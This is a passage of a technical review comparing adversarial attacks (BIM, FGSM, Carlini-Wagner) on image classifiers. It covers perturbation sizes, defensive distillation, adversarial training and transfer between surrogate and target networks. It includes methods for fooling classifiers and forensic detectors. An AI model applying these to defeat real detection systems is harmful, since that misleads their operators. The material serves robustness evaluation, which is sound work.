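Bernhard and colleagues' MNIST perturbations are smaller than Carlini and Wagner's, even for the easiest target, where the mean was 1.36. Their CIFAR-10 perturbations are more than twice as large as Carlini and Wagner's 0.17 for the easiest target. If Bernhard and colleagues ran the attack untargeted, as they did in their main tests, networks for the same dataset can differ by more than a factor of two, in either direction, in the perturbation size needed to fool them. A reader therefore cannot compare BIM's perturbation size from one paper with the Carlini-Wagner attack's from another, even if the norm, dataset and type of target match.

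The ratio between the norms is more stable. In Chen and colleagues' results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, the largest pixel change was 0.26 times the L2 size on MNIST and 0.11 times on CIFAR-10, close to the ratios above. Readers can therefore roughly estimate the L-infinity size when a paper reports only L2. For example, Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 size of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 suggests an L-infinity size of about 0.035, compared with 0.014 for BIM on the same network. However, the ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.37 when Bernhard and colleagues placed an additional network in front of the MNIST classifier, depending on how they trained the added network.

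*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* covers 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). It measures L-infinity perturbations with BIM and L2 perturbations with the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its results compare networks rather than attacks. Under both measures, the perturbation size an attack needs falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the network's classification error, so more accurate networks were easier to fool. This is another reason not to assume that the 2016 sizes hold for newer networks, since Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate when the best networks of the time reached 95%.

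The same paper tested success rates with random targets on up to 1,000 images per network, leaving out those the network already misclassified. FGSM reached its target in fewer than 3% of cases at every budget, while BIM achieved a high success rate on all 18 networks with ten steps. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. With κ = 40, its success rate dropped to almost zero on one MobileNet, a small network for phones, although that network was among those that took the smallest perturbations to fool. Its logits probably covered too narrow a range for the target's logit to exceed the others by 40. A white-box test should therefore use κ = 0, since a low success rate at a high κ can make a weak network look strong.

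### Defensive distillation: when the loss decides

Defensive distillation is the clearest case of a defence that stops one kind of loss without removing the adversarial examples. It adds a temperature T to the softmax, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a network at a high softmax temperature T, often 100, and records its class probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 before deploying it.

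During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so to produce confident probabilities the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and each of two other classes 0.005. The gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others must then be about 5.3 after the division, or about 530 before it. At T = 1, where the softmax uses the undivided logits, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²³⁰. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

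BIM uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, and the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is its probability minus 1. On the distilled network, all of these values round to zero. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore also zero, and BIM returns the original image whatever the perturbation budget or number of steps.

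A targeted attack can have the same problem. In exact arithmetic, the slope of −log p for the target class would be close to −1, as noted earlier. But the slope is lost when code computes the probability first, stores it as zero, and then takes the logarithm.

The Carlini-Wagner penalty uses the gap of 530 directly, so nothing rounds to zero. Larger logits only change the scale of the penalty, and the search over c corrects for that. In the earlier example, the margin started at 1.5 and fell by 3 per unit of distance, and c had to be at least ⅓. With logits 100 times larger, the margin starts at 150 and falls by 300 per unit. The attack still needs a distance of 0.5, but the minimum c drops to 0.0033.

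Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100. They report that all the previous attacks failed on them, while their L2 attack succeeded on 100% of images. Its mean L2 sizes, with the ordinary network before the slash and the distilled one after it, were:

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 / 1.7 | 1.76 / 2.2 | 2.60 / 2.9 |
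| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value and that the L2 attack performs only slightly worse against it. "Slightly" fits the MNIST results, where distillation raised the mean perturbation size for random targets by 25%, but not the CIFAR-10 results, where the mean rose by 82% for random targets and more than doubled for the easiest target. The perturbations were still small, since an L2 size of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 is a root-mean-square change of less than three grey levels.

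In the defence's original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid decline when they ran the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes pixels in pairs. With their L2 attack, however, the mean distance on MNIST had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with the Carlini-Wagner attack at eleven temperatures. On MNIST, the mean L2 size for random targets fluctuated between 1.94 and 2.30. On CIFAR-10, it rose almost steadily from 0.358 at T = 1 to 0.614 at T = 100. The mean for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.392, so retraining at T = 1 did not help, and the increase came with higher temperatures. The attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of random targets at every temperature on both datasets. Distillation at a high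 temperature seems to increase the perturbation needed on CIFAR-10, but by far less than the sharp drop in older attacks' success rates suggested.

Using logits instead of probabilities does not make JSMA work on distilled networks, because the attack treats a change in any class's logit as equally important. In Carlini and Wagner's example, it rejects a pixel change that raises the target's logit by 10 because the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, although that class has no chance of being predicted. Distillation makes such irrelevant differences 100 times larger. The Carlini-Wagner penalty avoids the problem by comparing the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes.

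An attacker with full access can also undo the scaling by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. This repairs the L-BFGS attack, but Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remains effective against FGSM and say they cannot explain why. FGSM's weakness on their ordinary networks, where it reached random targets on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, doesn't account for the failure. They give no result for BIM with the same correction, so their paper leaves open whether BIM's repeated steps would succeed where FGSM fails.

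If BIM has almost no effect on a network, the tester should count how many gradient entries are exactly zero. If most are, the attack failed because of limited numerical precision, and its failure is little evidence that the network is robust. Repeating the attack with the logits divided by a constant, or with the logit margin as the loss, shows whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget.

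### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes the network's decisions and not just the scale of its logits, so its effect persists when the attacker changes the loss. Chen and colleagues tested a mild form on MNIST. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 training images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, then added the resulting 9,000 examples to the training set with their correct labels and retrained the network. Accuracy on clean images stayed at or above 99%.

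The attack still succeeded on 100% of random targets, but its mean L2 size rose 25%, from 1.97 to 2.47, about the same increase as for distillation on MNIST. Also training on examples from the elastic-net attack raised the mean only to 2.51. The training examples stayed fixed while the network changed, so the network was never trained on perturbations computed for its new weights.

Bernhard and colleagues used the stronger method of Mądry and colleagues, which generates new adversarial examples with PGD throughout training. They then attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD and a step size of 0.01.

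| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary network | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 82% | 99.1% | 99% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 0% | 45% | 96.1% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0% | 41% | 89.3% | 79% |

PGD fooled the ordinary networks on every image, so these budgets are too large to reveal any difference between strong attacks on undefended networks. The trained CIFAR-10 network kept 41% accuracy under PGD, but the training had lowered its accuracy on clean images by ten percentage points. If the test included only images the network had classified correctly, as in the paper's main attacks, the 41% corresponds to about 32% of the whole test set.

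The MNIST figure may also be too high. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is up to 0.6 wide (0.3 on either side of the original value), so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 tests do not have this limitation because their range is only 0.06 wide.

For adversarially trained networks, whether the defence appears to work can depend on the norm. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD with twenty restarts at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Perturbations within that budget can have an L2 size of up to 8.4. Yet Rony and colleagues fooled a network from the same group with a mean L2 size of only 1.69, using the smallest perturbation that three attacks found for each image. Unless PGD missed many adversarial examples, most of those perturbations must have changed at least one pixel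 by more than 0.3. Training against small changes to every pixel had left the network vulnerable to larger changes in fewer pixels.

Newer methods found clearly smaller L2 perturbations on these MNIST networks than the Carlini-Wagner attack did. The gaps were much larger than the few per cent gained by changing the optimiser on Chen and colleagues' ordinary networks, so a tester has more reason to add a second L2 attack when the network is adversarially trained.

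### Where the two attacks stand now

Later attacks have kept the basic ideas of both methods and improved the search. The modern attack most similar to BIM is APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. APGD is also the main component of AutoAttack, a widely used suite that counts an image as robust only if every attack in it fails. A single BIM run uses a fixed step size and no other attacks, so an adversarially trained network will usually have higher accuracy against it than against AutoAttack.

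Among minimum-size attacks, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) placed DDN in the leading group but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack is still useful for checking a defence that may be interfering with cross-entropy gradients, and for comparison with the many earlier papers that report it. A new claim about the smallest perturbation that fools a network should be tested with DDN or another recent minimum-size attack as well.

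## Transfer from a surrogate that resembles the target

An adversarial example made on a surrogate works only if it also crosses the target's decision boundary. In white-box transfer, the surrogate and target agree on most ordinary images, but their boundaries differ because training started from different random weights or used different images. An image that has barely crossed the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's.

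The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 is especially prone to this problem because it searches for an input that only just changes the surrogate's label.

### Two targets for the linear example

Suppose the surrogate is the four-pixel linear classifier with weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a score of 0.9. The smallest perturbation that brings its score to zero has an L2 size of 0.18. If the target has the same score but weights of 2, 4, 2 and 1, this perturbation lowers the target's score by only 0.756, so the label doesn't change. The target is no more robust than the surrogate, since an attacker who knew its weights would also need a perturbation of only 0.18.

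A larger perturbation may succeed. When both perturbations are scaled to an L2 size of 0.21, the sign perturbation lowers each of the four pixels by 0.105, and the L2 perturbation lowers them by 0.168, 0.084, 0.084 and 0.042. The table shows how much each perturbation lowers the score on the surrogate and on two targets, from a starting score of 0.9 on all three.

| Classifier | Weights | Sign perturbation | L2 perturbation |
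|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.945, succeeds | 1.050, succeeds |
| First target | 2, 4, 2, 1 | 0.945, succeeds | 0.882, fails |
| Second target | 4, 2, 2, −1 | 0.735, fails | 0.966, succeeds |

The first target swaps the weights of two pixels. This doesn't affect the sign perturbation, which moves both pixels equally, but the L2 perturbation makes its largest change to a pixel with a smaller weight in the target. On the second target, lowering the last pixel raises the score. The sign perturbation moves that pixel by 0.105 and the L2 perturbation by 0.042, so the sign perturbation loses more of its effect. Which perturbation transfers better depends on how the surrogate and target differ.

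*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* gives a formula for this effect. If a perturbation of L2 size ε follows the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately:

ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. The length of g depends only on the target. The cosine is 1 in a white-box attack and smaller when the gradients point in different directions. In the linear example, all three sets of weights have length 5, and the cosines are 0.84 for the first target and 0.92 for the second. The formula gives 0.21 × 5 × 0.84 = 0.882 and 0.21 × 5 × 0.92 = 0.966, matching the table. On a neural network the formula is approximate, and it becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows or the loss curves more sharply.

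For the sign perturbation, the same approximation gives ε times the sum of the target's gradient magnitudes, with a pixel's magnitude subtracted instead of added where the surrogate's gradient has the opposite sign to the target's. That sum is 9 for the first target and 7 for the second.

### How kappa and epsilon buy a margin

Fooling the first target requires increasing the L2 perturbation from 0.18 to just over 0.214, which lowers the surrogate's score to −0.171. If the score is the gap between two logits, the attacker needs a κ slightly above 0.171 and a perturbation 19% larger than the minimum. The second target needs a κ of only about 0.078. An attacker who cannot see the target does not know how large κ must be, so they have to choose a generous value and accept a larger perturbation than some images require.

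A larger epsilon gives BIM a larger margin past the surrogate's decision boundary. The sign perturbation fools the surrogate at an epsilon just above 0.10 but needs 0.129 to fool the second target. When BIM runs all its iterations at a fixed budget, it keeps raising the loss after the surrogate's label has changed, so it usually ends some way past the boundary. Stopping at the first error, or searching for the smallest epsilon that works, removes most of this margin. Those versions are useful for measuring perturbation size in a white-box test, but they make BIM look weak in a transfer test.

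In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ sets the margin on the surrogate and the perturbation size varies between images, whereas in BIM, epsilon limits the perturbation size and the margin varies. Comparing the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 with BIM at a large epsilon therefore gives little evidence about which method transfers better, because only BIM can gain a margin on the surrogate.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack at rising kappa

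Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of κ with two MNIST networks of the same architecture, each trained on a different half of the training data. The attacker knew the target's architecture and had data from the same source, but did not have the target's weights or training images. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation must have moved the network's decision boundaries. Its larger logits cannot explain the result, because κ measures the margin on the surrogate, and multiplying all the target's logits by 100 would not move its boundaries. A change in the boundaries also fits the white-box results on MNIST, where attacks on the distilled network needed perturbations about 25% larger for randomly chosen target classes.

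A targeted example can be said to transfer if the target model outputs the class the attacker chose, or if it outputs any wrong class, which is easier to achieve. Carlini and Wagner plot both rates, and the rate for any wrong class is the appropriate one to compare with an untargeted BIM result.

Their account of this experiment gives no L2 sizes, so it does not show how much a κ of 20 enlarges the perturbation. A later experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives some idea of the sizes involved. It again used MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, and 98% of the adversarial examples transferred, at a mean L2 size of 5.1. The experiment was part of a test of a defence that retrains the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. The attacker knew how the defender had trained the network but had neither its weights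 nor its exact training data.

White-box attacks on networks trained on all the data had a mean L2 size of 2.05 for an ordinary network and 2.26 for the retrained one. Reliable transfer took a size of 5.1, more than twice as large. On an MNIST image, that is a root-mean-square change of 46 grey levels, compared with 19 for a size of 2.05. A near-100% transfer rate at κ = 20 would look less impressive if the perturbation size were reported with it.

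Chen and colleagues also used both attacks to transfer examples from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one. The attacker had full access to the ordinary network but not to the distilled one. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred better once κ was above 0, while BIM succeeded in fewer than 2% of cases. In their white-box tests, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest epsilon at which BIM worked. If they did the same here, the BIM examples barely crossed the ordinary network's decision boundary, and they failed to transfer more because of that choice of epsilon than because BIM uses sign steps.

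Chen and colleagues also found that too large a κ can reduce the transfer rate. The attack may fail to reach the required margin on the surrogate, which leaves no example to transfer.

### BIM between two copies of Inception v3

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues ran BIM at a fixed budget, which can move an image past the surrogate's decision boundary by some margin. They trained two Inception v3 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training images. This setup assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and has all the training data, so the surrogate resembles the target about as closely as it can without sharing its weights.

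They made examples from 1,000 images at a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, using each network in turn as the surrogate. The transfer rate includes only examples that changed the surrogate's answer from correct to wrong. The error rates include all 1,000 images, even those the networks misclassify without an attack (about 22% for an ordinary Inception v3). The table shows both directions where their results differed.

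| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Transfer rate | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65%, 66% | 56%, 58% | 52% |
| BIM | 78%, 79% | 46%, 41% | 51%, 50% |
| Least-likely-class version | 100%, 99% | 13%, 15% | 32%, 35% |

The least-likely-class version is by far the strongest attack on the surrogate and the weakest on the target. It fooled the surrogate on nearly every image, but about six in seven of the images that succeeded there failed against a network with the same architecture and training data. The earlier advice to include a targeted version of BIM therefore applies to white-box tests. A transfer test that used only that version would greatly overstate the target's robustness.

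FGSM and BIM cause almost the same error rate on the target. FGSM has a higher transfer rate, but it fools the surrogate less often, so it has fewer successful examples to transfer. FGSM has a clearer advantage in top-5 error on the target, which was 28% to 29% for FGSM and 17% to 19% for BIM.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's weights, though they did not test this. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* supports the idea with a comparison of ImageNet networks. BIM attacks made on one trained network, without access to the target's weights, usually transferred better with fewer iterations. Doubling the iterations is a sensible check on a white-box result, but it may lower the success rate in a transfer test.

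A larger perturbation limit helped transfer much more than it helped the white-box attack. When Kurakin and colleagues raised epsilon from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. The white-box success rate had almost stopped rising, so it did not reflect the gain in transfer. A transfer curve therefore needs to extend to larger perturbations than a white-box curve for the same network.

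These BIM rates are well below the near-100% that Carlini and Wagner reached with κ = 20, but the comparison is unfair because the datasets and networks are very different and only BIM had a fixed budget. Ranking the attacks requires running both on the same pair of networks and measuring the perturbations in the same way.

### Both attacks on the same pair of networks

*Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting close to this one. Its networks detect whether someone has altered a photograph by median filtering (a kind of smoothing), resizing or adding noise. The attacker changes an altered image further so that the detector accepts it as an original.

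In their same-architecture tests, Li and colleagues trained the surrogate on uncompressed photographs from cameras and the target on photographs from phones and tablets. The attacker knew the target's architecture and task but had data from a different source, which makes the test slightly harder than white-box transfer as defined earlier. The researchers attacked 500 grey-scale patches of 128 × 128 pixels in each test.

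Both attacks ran until the surrogate's logit for the wrong class exceeded all others by a chosen margin. BIM therefore had no fixed perturbation budget, and the margin worked like κ for both methods. Li and colleagues controlled attack strength by margin rather than perturbation size because they had found that a larger perturbation did not always produce a stronger example.

They report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the root-mean-square change. For an image with n pixel values, it converts to an L2 size on the 0-to-1 scale by:

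‖δ‖₂ = √n · 10^(−PSNR/20)

The next table gives the transfer rates for median filtering with BSnet, a small network of three convolutional layers. The L2 sizes come from applying this formula to the mean PSNR, so they are approximate. Both attacks fooled the surrogate on all or nearly all the patches at every margin.

| Logit margin | Carlini-Wagner, transfer rate | Carlini-Wagner, L2 size | BIM, transfer rate | BIM, L2 size |
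|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03 | 4.8% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 60.0% | 0.31 | 65.0% | 0.46 |
| 80 | 82.0% | 0.52 | 88.0% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 0.70 | 97.4% | 0.92 |

With no required margin, the Carlini-Wagner attack almost always fools the surrogate but almost never fools the target. BIM transfers slightly better because its steps are large. Li and colleagues found that one or two steps were enough to cross the decision boundary on a larger network, and steps that large tend to land some distance past it.

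BIM transfers more often at every margin in this table, but it also changes the image more. At an L2 size of about 0.7, the Carlini-Wagner attack transfers more often, at 95.0% compared with 88.0% for BIM. The table below gives a similar comparison for each of Li and colleagues' five same-architecture tests, pairing two results in which the attack with the higher transfer rate also has the smaller perturbation. VGG-16 is an object-recognition network with 13 convolutional layers.

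| Task and network | Carlini-Wagner | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Median filtering, BSnet | 95.0% at 0.70 | 88.0% at 0.71 |
| Median filtering, VGG-16 | 91.6% at 0.23 | 74.4% at 0.32 |
| Resizing, BSnet | 39.2% at 0.65 | 53.0% at 0.51 |
| Resizing, VGG-16 | 65.2% at 0.66 | 42.6% at 0.71 |
| Added noise, BSnet | 78.0% at 0.43 | 54.4% at 0.74 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack does better in four of the five tests, and BIM does better in the resizing test with BSnet. With a sufficient margin, the Carlini-Wagner attack can therefore transfer at least as well as BIM at the same L2 size. However, measuring by L2 size favours the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Li and colleagues do not report L-infinity sizes, by which BIM would probably compare better. Their detectors respond more to fine pixel statistics than to image content, so the ranking may not hold for object recognition.

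Margins aren't comparable across surrogates. For median filtering, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached a margin of 80 on BSnet with an L2 perturbation of about 0.5, but a perturbation of about the same size reached a margin of only 13 on VGG-16. A paper's recommendation of κ = 20 therefore applies to the surrogate used in that paper. Someone using a different surrogate should raise κ in steps and report the perturbation size at each step.

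A larger margin can also move an image too far. Li and colleagues describe examples that crossed a second boundary on the target, which then classified them correctly again while the surrogate still misclassified them. They saw this between two different architectures, but the explanation does not depend on the architectures being different.

### A simpler surrogate can work better than a close copy

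Copying the target's architecture is not always the best choice. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* compares surrogates of high and low complexity. The low-complexity surrogates are more strongly regularised, which means that a penalty or limit during training keeps them from fitting their data too closely. A highly complex surrogate can have an irregular loss, with peaks that depend on the images in its training set. An attack may climb one of these peaks and stop, even though a second model of the same kind, trained on other images, lacks that peak.

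The experiments used MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. The attacker knew that the target took pixels as input but did not know its type, weights or training images, and could not query it. The surrogate and the target each had 5,900 training images from the same source, with none in common. The models included small neural networks, logistic regression and support vector machines, each in a high-complexity and a low-complexity version. For the neural network, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) was 0 in the high-complexity version and 0.01 in the low-complexity one.

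The attack followed the gradient to raise the loss as far as possible within an L2 budget, so it was most similar to the L2 version of BIM, though it was neither BIM nor Carlini-Wagner. Like BIM at a fixed budget, it used any remaining perturbation to push the example further past the boundary.

On average, examples from low-complexity surrogates transferred better, most visibly at an L2 budget of 2. The difference was statistically significant for every type of model that the gradient attack could use. Surrogates trained on 1,180 images, 20% of the attacker's set, did about as well as those trained on the full set. These averages cover targets of every type, so they do not show how well examples transfer when the surrogate and target share an architecture. The models were also far smaller than an ImageNet classifier.

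It also took larger perturbations to fool the simpler surrogates. An attacker who picks the surrogate that is easiest to fool may therefore pick the one whose examples transfer worst. The cosine between the two models' gradients is a better guide, and in these experiments it correlated with how much of the white-box error rate remained after transfer. A tester who owns the target can compute it from one gradient per image on each model, without running an attack. A real attacker lacks the target's gradients, but can train several surrogates with different amounts of weight decay and keep the examples that fool most of them.

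## Transfer from a surrogate with a different architecture

Petrov and Hospedales ran both attacks on the same images under the same L-infinity limits, so their study directly compares how the two transfer between architectures. They took about 500 images from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes and attacked five networks: VGG16, VGG19, Inception v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet v2. They also used two ensembles as surrogates, one combining the two VGG networks and the other combining the remaining three networks.

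Petrov and Hospedales first looked for settings strong enough to fool the surrogate on nearly every image, regardless of how much the image changed. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they chose a κ of 50, 100 iterations and five searches over c. Both attacks were untargeted and cut the surrogate's accuracy to about 2% or less. They then clipped the finished images to a series of limits and tested them on every network. The table gives the average success rate for each attack's strongest surrogate.

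| L-infinity limit (0–255) | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 40 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 60 | 87% | 89% | 85% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack have the same success rate at a perturbation limit of 10. BIM leads by eight to ten percentage points at limits between 20 and 40, where the noise is easy to see, and then almost stops improving.

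These averages overstate transfer because they include results on the surrogate itself. The Carlini-Wagner examples came from VGG19. The BIM examples probably came from the VGG ensemble, which Petrov and Hospedales name as BIM's strongest surrogate for small perturbations. If so, the attacker had the weights of two of the tested networks for BIM but only one for Carlini-Wagner.

The averages can be roughly corrected if they cover the five single networks. If both VGG networks mislabelled every image, the other three would have an average error rate of only 13% at a limit of 10, for either attack. At a limit of 20, the rate would be 50% for BIM and 37% for Carlini-Wagner. BIM's lead would disappear only if VGG16 had mislabelled 60% or fewer of the Carlini-Wagner examples.

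The learning rate of 7 that Petrov and Hospedales use for the Carlini-Wagner attack is a more serious problem. The attack uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each entry of the tanh variable w by about the learning rate. A change of 7 turns a mid-grey pixel almost completely black or white. Clipping the perturbation to a limit of 20 then leaves nearly every pixel 20 levels from its original value, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, which is almost the same change that FGSM makes.

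The Carlini-Wagner and FGSM columns never differ by more than two points, which fits this explanation. The settings alone do not prove it, because later steps may have changed the images further. But the table may mainly compare many sign steps with one, rather than BIM with a normal Carlini-Wagner run. Even a normal run would be at a disadvantage under an L-infinity limit, as in the linear example.

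Petrov and Hospedales also plotted the results against structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality that tracks human perception better than average pixel change. These plots matched the L-infinity ones, but both used the same clipped images, so the match is not an independent check on the norm.

### Two other studies with both attacks

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, ran both attacks with full access to the model, but their transfer test omitted BIM and used DenseNet for both the surrogate and the targets. The surrogate was an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, while the two targets were trained with mean squared error. One target represented each class by a codeword, a random list of 128 numbers.

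On CIFAR-10, the transferred Carlini-Wagner examples cut accuracy from 93.1% to 48.3% on the first target and from 93.0% to 61.2% on the codeword network. On MNIST, they had almost no effect on either target. A version of BIM with momentum left accuracy at about 90% or higher on both CIFAR-10 targets, but its perturbations were limited to 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no such limit, so these figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

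The white-box comparison is uneven too. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 2.2%, while BIM with a budget of 0.01 reduced it to 75.1%. Saito and Roy used a BIM step of 0.05, five times that budget, so each step moved a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. BIM did no better than FGSM, which reduced accuracy to 74.3%.

A transfer test can expose a faulty white-box attack, as it did for the codeword network. Carlini-Wagner examples computed on that network reduced its accuracy to 58.3%, and examples made on the surrogate reduced it to 61.2%. The gap should be much larger, because the white-box attack has full access to the network. The standard attack assumes that each class has its own logit, but the codeword network represents classes as codewords. When Saito and Roy adapted the penalty to measure distances between codewords, the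 targeted success rate rose from 36.8% to 85.9%.

The robustness benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes both attacks and both norms, but its L-infinity transfer curves cover only FGSM, BIM and two of BIM's successors. It therefore cannot confirm or overturn Petrov and Hospedales's ranking either.

### How often BIM examples transfer

BIM examples transfer less well to a different architecture, though a small change may make no difference. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made examples on two copies of Inception v3 and tested them on an Inception v3 with a different activation function and on Inception v4. Among examples that fooled the copy they were made on, 45% and 40% also fooled the network with the new activation function, about the same as between the two copies. On Inception v4, the rates fell to 33% and 30%.

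Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) covered more architectures in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They ran ten steps of BIM at a budget of 16 on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. In the table below, rows are surrogates and columns are targets.

| BIM success rate | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
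| Inception v4 | 35.8% | 99.9% | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 37.8% | 20.8% | 99.6% | 22.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 98.6% |

BIM fools every surrogate on almost every image, but the same examples fool other networks on an average of only 24% of images. Transfer is asymmetric. Examples made on Inception v4 fool Inception v3 on 35.8% of images, but those made on Inception v3 fool Inception v4 on 22.8%. Inception v3 is the easiest target for every surrogate, so the success rate for one pair of networks reflects the target as much as the attack.

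Transfer rates varied even more in later tests, so a single black-box transfer rate means little unless both networks are named. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, ran BIM on ResNet-50 at the same budget. It fooled DenseNet-121, VGG16, ResNet-152 and MobileNetV2 on 75% to 85% of images, but Inception v3 on only 35%. These rates are slightly inflated because they include some images that the networks misclassified without an attack.

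Dong, Liao and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target. BIM soon reached 100% success on the surrogate, while its success rate on the target grew roughly linearly across the whole range.

They did not test the Carlini-Wagner attack, on the grounds that attacks of its type cannot directly control the perturbation size. They could still have compared it with other attacks by counting every example whose perturbation exceeded the size limit as a failure.

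With L2 steps and an L2 budget of 16√n, where n is the number of pixel values, BIM's average transfer rate rose from 24% to 42%. This budget allows every perturbation that the L-infinity budget of 16 allows, and many others, so the increase is not evidence that L2 steps transfer better at an equal size.

### Whether BIM overfits its surrogate

In the tests at an L-infinity budget of 16, FGSM transferred better than BIM in ten of the twelve pairs, with an average success rate of 29%. This pattern led Kurakin and colleagues to suggest overfitting. Dong, Liao and colleagues agree, and argue that because BIM always follows the current gradient, it easily gets stuck on irregular peaks in the surrogate's loss that other networks lack.

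Their evidence is that BIM's transfer rate gradually fell as they raised the number of iterations from one to ten. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that more iterations raised the transfer rate when the step size was fixed, and that with enough iterations BIM transferred better than FGSM. Larger steps also raised the transfer rate when the number of iterations was fixed.

The two experiments changed different things. Dong, Liao and colleagues divided the budget by the number of iterations to get the step size, so more iterations meant smaller steps. With a budget of 16 levels, ten iterations give steps of 1.6. A pixel whose gradient is positive in eight steps and negative in two ends 9.6 levels from its original value, whereas FGSM would move it 16. With a fixed step of 4 and 20 iterations, the same pixel could reach the limit in four steps. A negative gradient would then move it back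 to 12, but the next positive one would return it to 16.

BIM with shrinking steps tends to produce perturbations with a smaller L2 size than FGSM's under the same L-infinity budget. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between BIM's transfer rate and the L2 size of its perturbations. At least part of BIM's apparent overfitting may come from leaving some of the budget unused.

BIM's direction must have improved with more iterations, because FGSM already moves almost every pixel by the full budget and BIM could not overtake it through a larger L2 size alone. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that long runs always overfit. The L2 tests by Dong, Liao and colleagues support the same conclusion, since the one-step attack and BIM both averaged 42% even though BIM's total movement could not exceed the length of the single step.

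Two results from the previous section still favour overfitting as an explanation. Shorter BIM runs transferred better in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. The least-likely-class version transferred poorly, though it uses the same step size and number of steps as ordinary BIM. Without the L2 sizes from those tests, it is unclear how much of either result comes from perturbation size. A cleaner experiment would compare short and long runs at equal L2 and L-infinity sizes.

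Zhang and colleagues also compared BIM with cross-entropy loss to BIM with a Carlini-Wagner loss based on logits, using 20 iterations with a step size of 4. The transfer rates differed by about two percentage points at most, and neither loss did better on every target. This suggests that the logit loss alone gives the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack little advantage in untargeted transfer, although the experiment did not run the full attack.

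### Momentum and other successors

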